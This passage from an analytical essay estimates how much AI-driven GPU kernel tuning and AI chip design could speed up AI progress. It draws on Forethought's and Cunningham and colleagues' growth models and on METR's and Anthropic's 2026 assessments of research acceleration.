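> log₁₀(2.5) ≈ 0.40 years of growth, or just under five months

A rise to 70 percent, about the level of the best attention kernels, would give a factor of 1.75, or three months of growth. The gain looks larger when compared with growth in hardware alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year, and at that rate a factor of 2.5 takes about nine months.

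The 52-fold speedup in Anthropic's training-code test would equal 1.7 years on Forethought's scale, but frontier training code has far less room for tuning.

The gain could still look like an acceleration while it lasts. If a company went from 40 to 100 percent within a year, its effective compute would grow 25-fold that year instead of tenfold. Measured in orders of magnitude, progress would be 1.4 times as fast that year, then return to its old pace. If the same improvement took five years, progress would be only 8 percent faster during that time.

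### Forethought's model of AI research

Forethought models what happens once AI can do all the research at an AI company. In the model, 30 AI systems replace each human researcher, and each one thinks 30 times as fast. Computing power then stays fixed, so all further progress comes from software, which includes algorithms, data and training methods. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, which helps them improve the software again.

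Whether progress speeds up depends on a number called r, the returns to software research. It is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. The model gives the time for each doubling of software:

> next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p × (1/r − 1))

The other parameter, p, is the number of times the pace of progress doubles if twice as many researchers work in parallel. Forethought's median value for p is 0.3. Its values for r range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates only if r is greater than 1. At the median r, each doubling takes 3 percent less time than the one before, compared with 14 percent less when r is 3.6 and 37 percent more when r is 0.4.

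Forethought estimates that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude from its limits when this process begins. As software improves, r falls steadily and reaches zero at the limit. With median values, r drops below 1 after slightly less than two orders of magnitude of improvement, and progress then slows. From its simulations, Forethought estimates about a 60 percent chance that the process would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20 percent chance that it would fit more than ten.

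The table compares possible kernel gains with that distance.

| Rise in utilization | Gain | Share of 6 orders of magnitude | Share of 16 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% to 50% | 1.25 | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| 40% to 70% | 1.75 | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 40% to 100% | 2.5 | 6.6% | 2.5% |

Forethought measures the distance by how many arithmetic operations a company needs to train a model of a given ability, so tuning doesn't cover any of it. A better-tuned kernel does the same operations in less time, which has much the same effect as buying more chips. Reformulations that save arithmetic do count, but those in Muon and causal attention reduced the arithmetic for one part of a model by at most about a factor of two. New model designs, better data and better training methods would have to cover almost all of the distance.

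A one-off gain could still have a lasting effect on timing. In the model, the pace of research depends equally on the AI researchers' work and on the computing power for experiments. Faster kernels would let the same chips run more of both. With Forethought's median values, 2.5 times as much of each would make software progress about 1.7 times as fast (2.5^0.6), so every later doubling would take about 60% as long as it otherwise would. The company would reach the same limit sooner, but r would be no higher at any point along the way.

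*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes this distinction in general terms. In its basic model, higher research productivity can speed up progress without changing whether the process amplifies itself.

Much of the gain from kernel optimization will probably have been made before AI can do all the research. Forethought expects earlier AI systems to find many of the easiest software improvements, and kernels are among the first things companies have AI work on.

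### How uncertain the estimates are

Forethought reached its median for r through a series of judgments, starting from data on computer vision, where training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. It raises this figure to 2.8 because efficiency gains also allow more capable models, then to 4 to include improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to 3 because computing power for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get larger hardware to develop algorithms for, and to 1.2 because returns worsen over time. A slightly different choice at almost any step could put the median below 1.

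The adjustment for larger hardware resembles the argument that kernel gains recur. Forethought suggests that researchers may have found easy improvements at each new scale of hardware because nobody had designed algorithms for that scale before. If hardware stayed fixed, these easy improvements would run out.

The distance to the limits is even less certain. Forethought compares a training run of 10²⁸ operations with its estimate of 10²⁴ for a lifetime of human learning. The gap is about four orders of magnitude, which it widens to a range of two to six. It then adds four to ten more for ways to improve on human learning, such as better data and fewer physical constraints. It acknowledges that there is no historical precedent for a gain this large. The biggest it found was two orders of magnitude in three years, in the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2, an early language model.

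Forethought notes that Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, by contrast, doubt such a process would last for more than one order of magnitude. If they are right, a 2.5-fold gain from kernels would be about 40 percent of the total on a log scale, so kernel tuning would no longer be a minor contribution.

Experiments could also hold research back more than Forethought assumes. In its formula, extra AI researchers partly make up for a shortage of computing power, but nobody knows how well that works in practice. Faster kernels would help more if experiments were the main bottleneck, since the same chips could run more of them. But faster kernels could relieve the shortage only once unless demand for experiments stopped growing. The gains from better algorithms may also depend on scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that much past algorithmic progress helped large training runs more than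 small ones, so better algorithms might bring little further gain until a company had more computing power.

### Whether the loop sustains itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating without more human researchers or more training compute. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration, and in their model it requires:

> return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

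They estimate the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Each 1 percent improvement in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the score. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

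To estimate the actual productivity gain per point, Cunningham and colleagues compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies in early 2025 hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 percent per point. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold estimate very likely too high, so the actual gain per point was probably lower.

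A loop below the threshold still amplifies gains from kernels. At 9 percent per point, the product is about 0.6. A 10 percent gain in effective compute would lead to research that added another 6 percent, then 3.6 percent, and so on. The total gain would level off near 25 percent. The first 10 percent could come from kernels, chips or anything else that gets more useful computation out of a company's budget.

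Kernel tuning also fits what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They divide a company's algorithms into those that AI helps to improve and those that it doesn't. If AI rapidly improves the first group, progress accelerates until that group reaches its limit or the second group accounts for most of the cost. They expect AI to help most where results are quick to check, as in inference optimization. A test program can time a kernel within seconds, while comparing two model architectures may take weeks of training.

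Two of the authors had called the calibration "very loose" in a July research note from METR (2026) and said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. One reason is that the 9 percent is an average over a period when AI became much more useful. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that internal coding's share of research compute had grown 100-fold in six months. Faster inference kernels are worth more to a company whose AI researchers use that much of its computing power.

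More recent survey results are also higher. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, reports that in the autumn of 2026, Anthropic staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that. If the internal model scored less than about five points above Mythos 5, the doubling would amount to a gain of more than 15 percent per point. But the 12-fold figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and people's own estimates of their productivity are a poor measure of how much research a company produces.

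Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* makes a more general objection. It accepts that AI will become central to developing AI, but predicts that friction will keep progress closer to linear than exponential, with more waste and repetition as companies add agents. Amazon's kernel agents showed similar waste on a small scale when they queued for GPUs that were mostly idle.

### Anthropic's measured acceleration

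Anthropic tracks the pace of its own progress because its safety policy sets a threshold for it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets the threshold if three conditions hold: it makes, or expects to make, two years of baseline progress in one year; AI plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the increase; and the trend seems likely to produce even greater acceleration. A large one-off gain from kernels could help Anthropic double its pace for a year, but it wouldn't by itself meet the last condition.

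Anthropic's assessment changed quickly in 2026:

| Date | Document | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| July | Claude Opus 5 system card | Threshold not met |
| August | Risk report | Acceleration of less than twofold |
| September | Claude Opus 5.5 system card | Speedup of at least 1.5 times |
| November 9 | Claude Mythos 5.2 system card | Threshold not met by this model, with some uncertainty |
| November 10 | Amended IPO filing | Threshold met, based on expected future models and the overall rate of progress |

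The July assessment is in Anthropic's system card. The September figure comes from thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and Zinner reports the others. The two November statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where Anthropic expects its research to go. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which future models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

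METR had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic's benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also found it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July, although Zinner notes that most of the researchers involved leaned toward thinking they had not.

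Kernels can't explain an acceleration of this size on their own. If effective compute had been growing tenfold a year and scores rise in proportion to its logarithm, a year of progress at 1.9 times the old pace is equivalent to an extra 0.9 orders of magnitude of effective compute, or a factor of eight. Perfect tuning from 40 percent utilization would supply only a factor of 2.5. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. If it measured training compute in operations, that growth would have included any gains from better training kernels. Better kernels could still have contributed by making experiments and AI researchers cheaper to run.

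Outsiders can't check how much they contributed. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that revealing what drives the speedup could help other companies go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

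### When AI also designs the chips

Kernel gains would recur more often if AI brought new chips to market sooner. OpenAI reports that its models improved parts of AMD's flagship GPU design by up to 14 percent on a combined measure of power, performance and area. The models rewrote the code that describes the chip's circuits, and design software from Synopsys checked that each circuit still behaved the same. OpenAI calls this roughly a year of progress in less than five months. AMD has put some of the changes in a design it sent for manufacturing and is keeping others for later chips.

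OpenAI also used its models on Jalapeño, its own inference chip. It estimates that the models' changes cut the circuit area of the matrix unit by about 10 percent and of the vector unit, which handles other parallel work, by 13 percent. One redesigned multiplier uses about 15 percent less area and takes one clock cycle instead of two. OpenAI has tested these changes in finished chips, so they are better established than the AMD results. But all the figures come from OpenAI, and "up to 14 percent" doesn't give the average improvement or the gain for a complete GPU.

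Faster design shortens only part of the wait for a new chip. Suppose a company develops one chip at a time, with a year of design followed by a year of manufacturing and testing. If design took five months, a chip would arrive every 17 months rather than every 24. If each chip doubled the peak rate, annual growth in that rate would rise from 41 to 63 percent. Even with instant design, chips would arrive no more than once a year. In practice, chipmakers work on several generations at once, so a long manufacturing time delays each chip but doesn't necessarily make new chips less frequent. Scaling up production would still take about another year.

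Better circuits don't always require new kernel work. The AMD changes preserve what each circuit does, so existing kernels should run on the improved chip without a rewrite. The kernels would need retuning if AMD used the saved area to speed up only the matrix units, as NVIDIA did with the B200. In that case, a shorter design cycle would make faster tuning more valuable, as in the lag model.

Completely new designs would create more kernel work. OpenAI tested five models on two small open-source processors. All five scored higher designing a processor from written requirements than improving an existing one. New designs had some advantage in the test because they could leave out features such as performance counters. But if AI makes new chips cheap enough to design, more companies may build their own, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño. Each chip with its own instructions would need its own kernels,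 even if the time between generations stayed the same.

### Predictions for the next generation

The three views of kernel gains differ on what happens when a new chip arrives. On the saturating view, most existing kernels carry over well, or the chipmaker supplies good code, so agents have little to add. On the shorter-lag view, each chip reopens a large gap, and agents close it in days or weeks, returning utilization to its previous level. On the recurring view, agents close the gap and also keep finding new algorithms, which speed up the same job more than the hardware improvement alone would.

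Attention performance on Rubin could help distinguish the three views. FlashAttention-4 reached 1,613 TFLOPS in BF16 on the B200, and Rubin's preliminary BF16 peak is about 1.8 times the B200's. At the same utilization, attention on Rubin would run at about 2,870 TFLOPS. The figures below are rough estimates of what each view implies.

| BF16 attention on Rubin | Saturating | Shorter lag | Recurring |
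|---|---|---|---|
| B200 code, with only the changes needed to run | At least 2,600 TFLOPS | As low as 1,600 | As low as 1,600 |
| Speedup from agents | At most 1.1 times | Up to 1.8 times | More than 1.8 times |
| Best speed compared with the B200 | About 1.8 times | About 1.8 times | Well above 1.8 times |
| Best speed on the following chip | Rises with the peak rate | Rises with the peak rate | Again rises faster than the peak rate |

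To assess the recurring view, researchers would have to measure speed by how long the same attention job takes, because a new algorithm may do fewer operations. They would also have to account for other hardware changes. If Rubin computed exponentials much faster, as the B300 does, attention could speed up by more than 1.8 times without any new algorithm.

Results for a single chip can't establish the recurring view, since one successful reformulation is also a one-off gain. Such gains would have to continue for at least two chip generations. The evidence would be more convincing if agents found the new algorithms themselves rather than just implementing ones people had described.

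Even recurring gains might add little to the pace of AI progress. The regular reformulations in the earlier example added 14 percent a year. If effective compute already grows tenfold a year, this would raise its growth to 11.4-fold, or about 6 percent more orders of magnitude per year. To double the pace, kernel work would have to supply another factor of ten every year.
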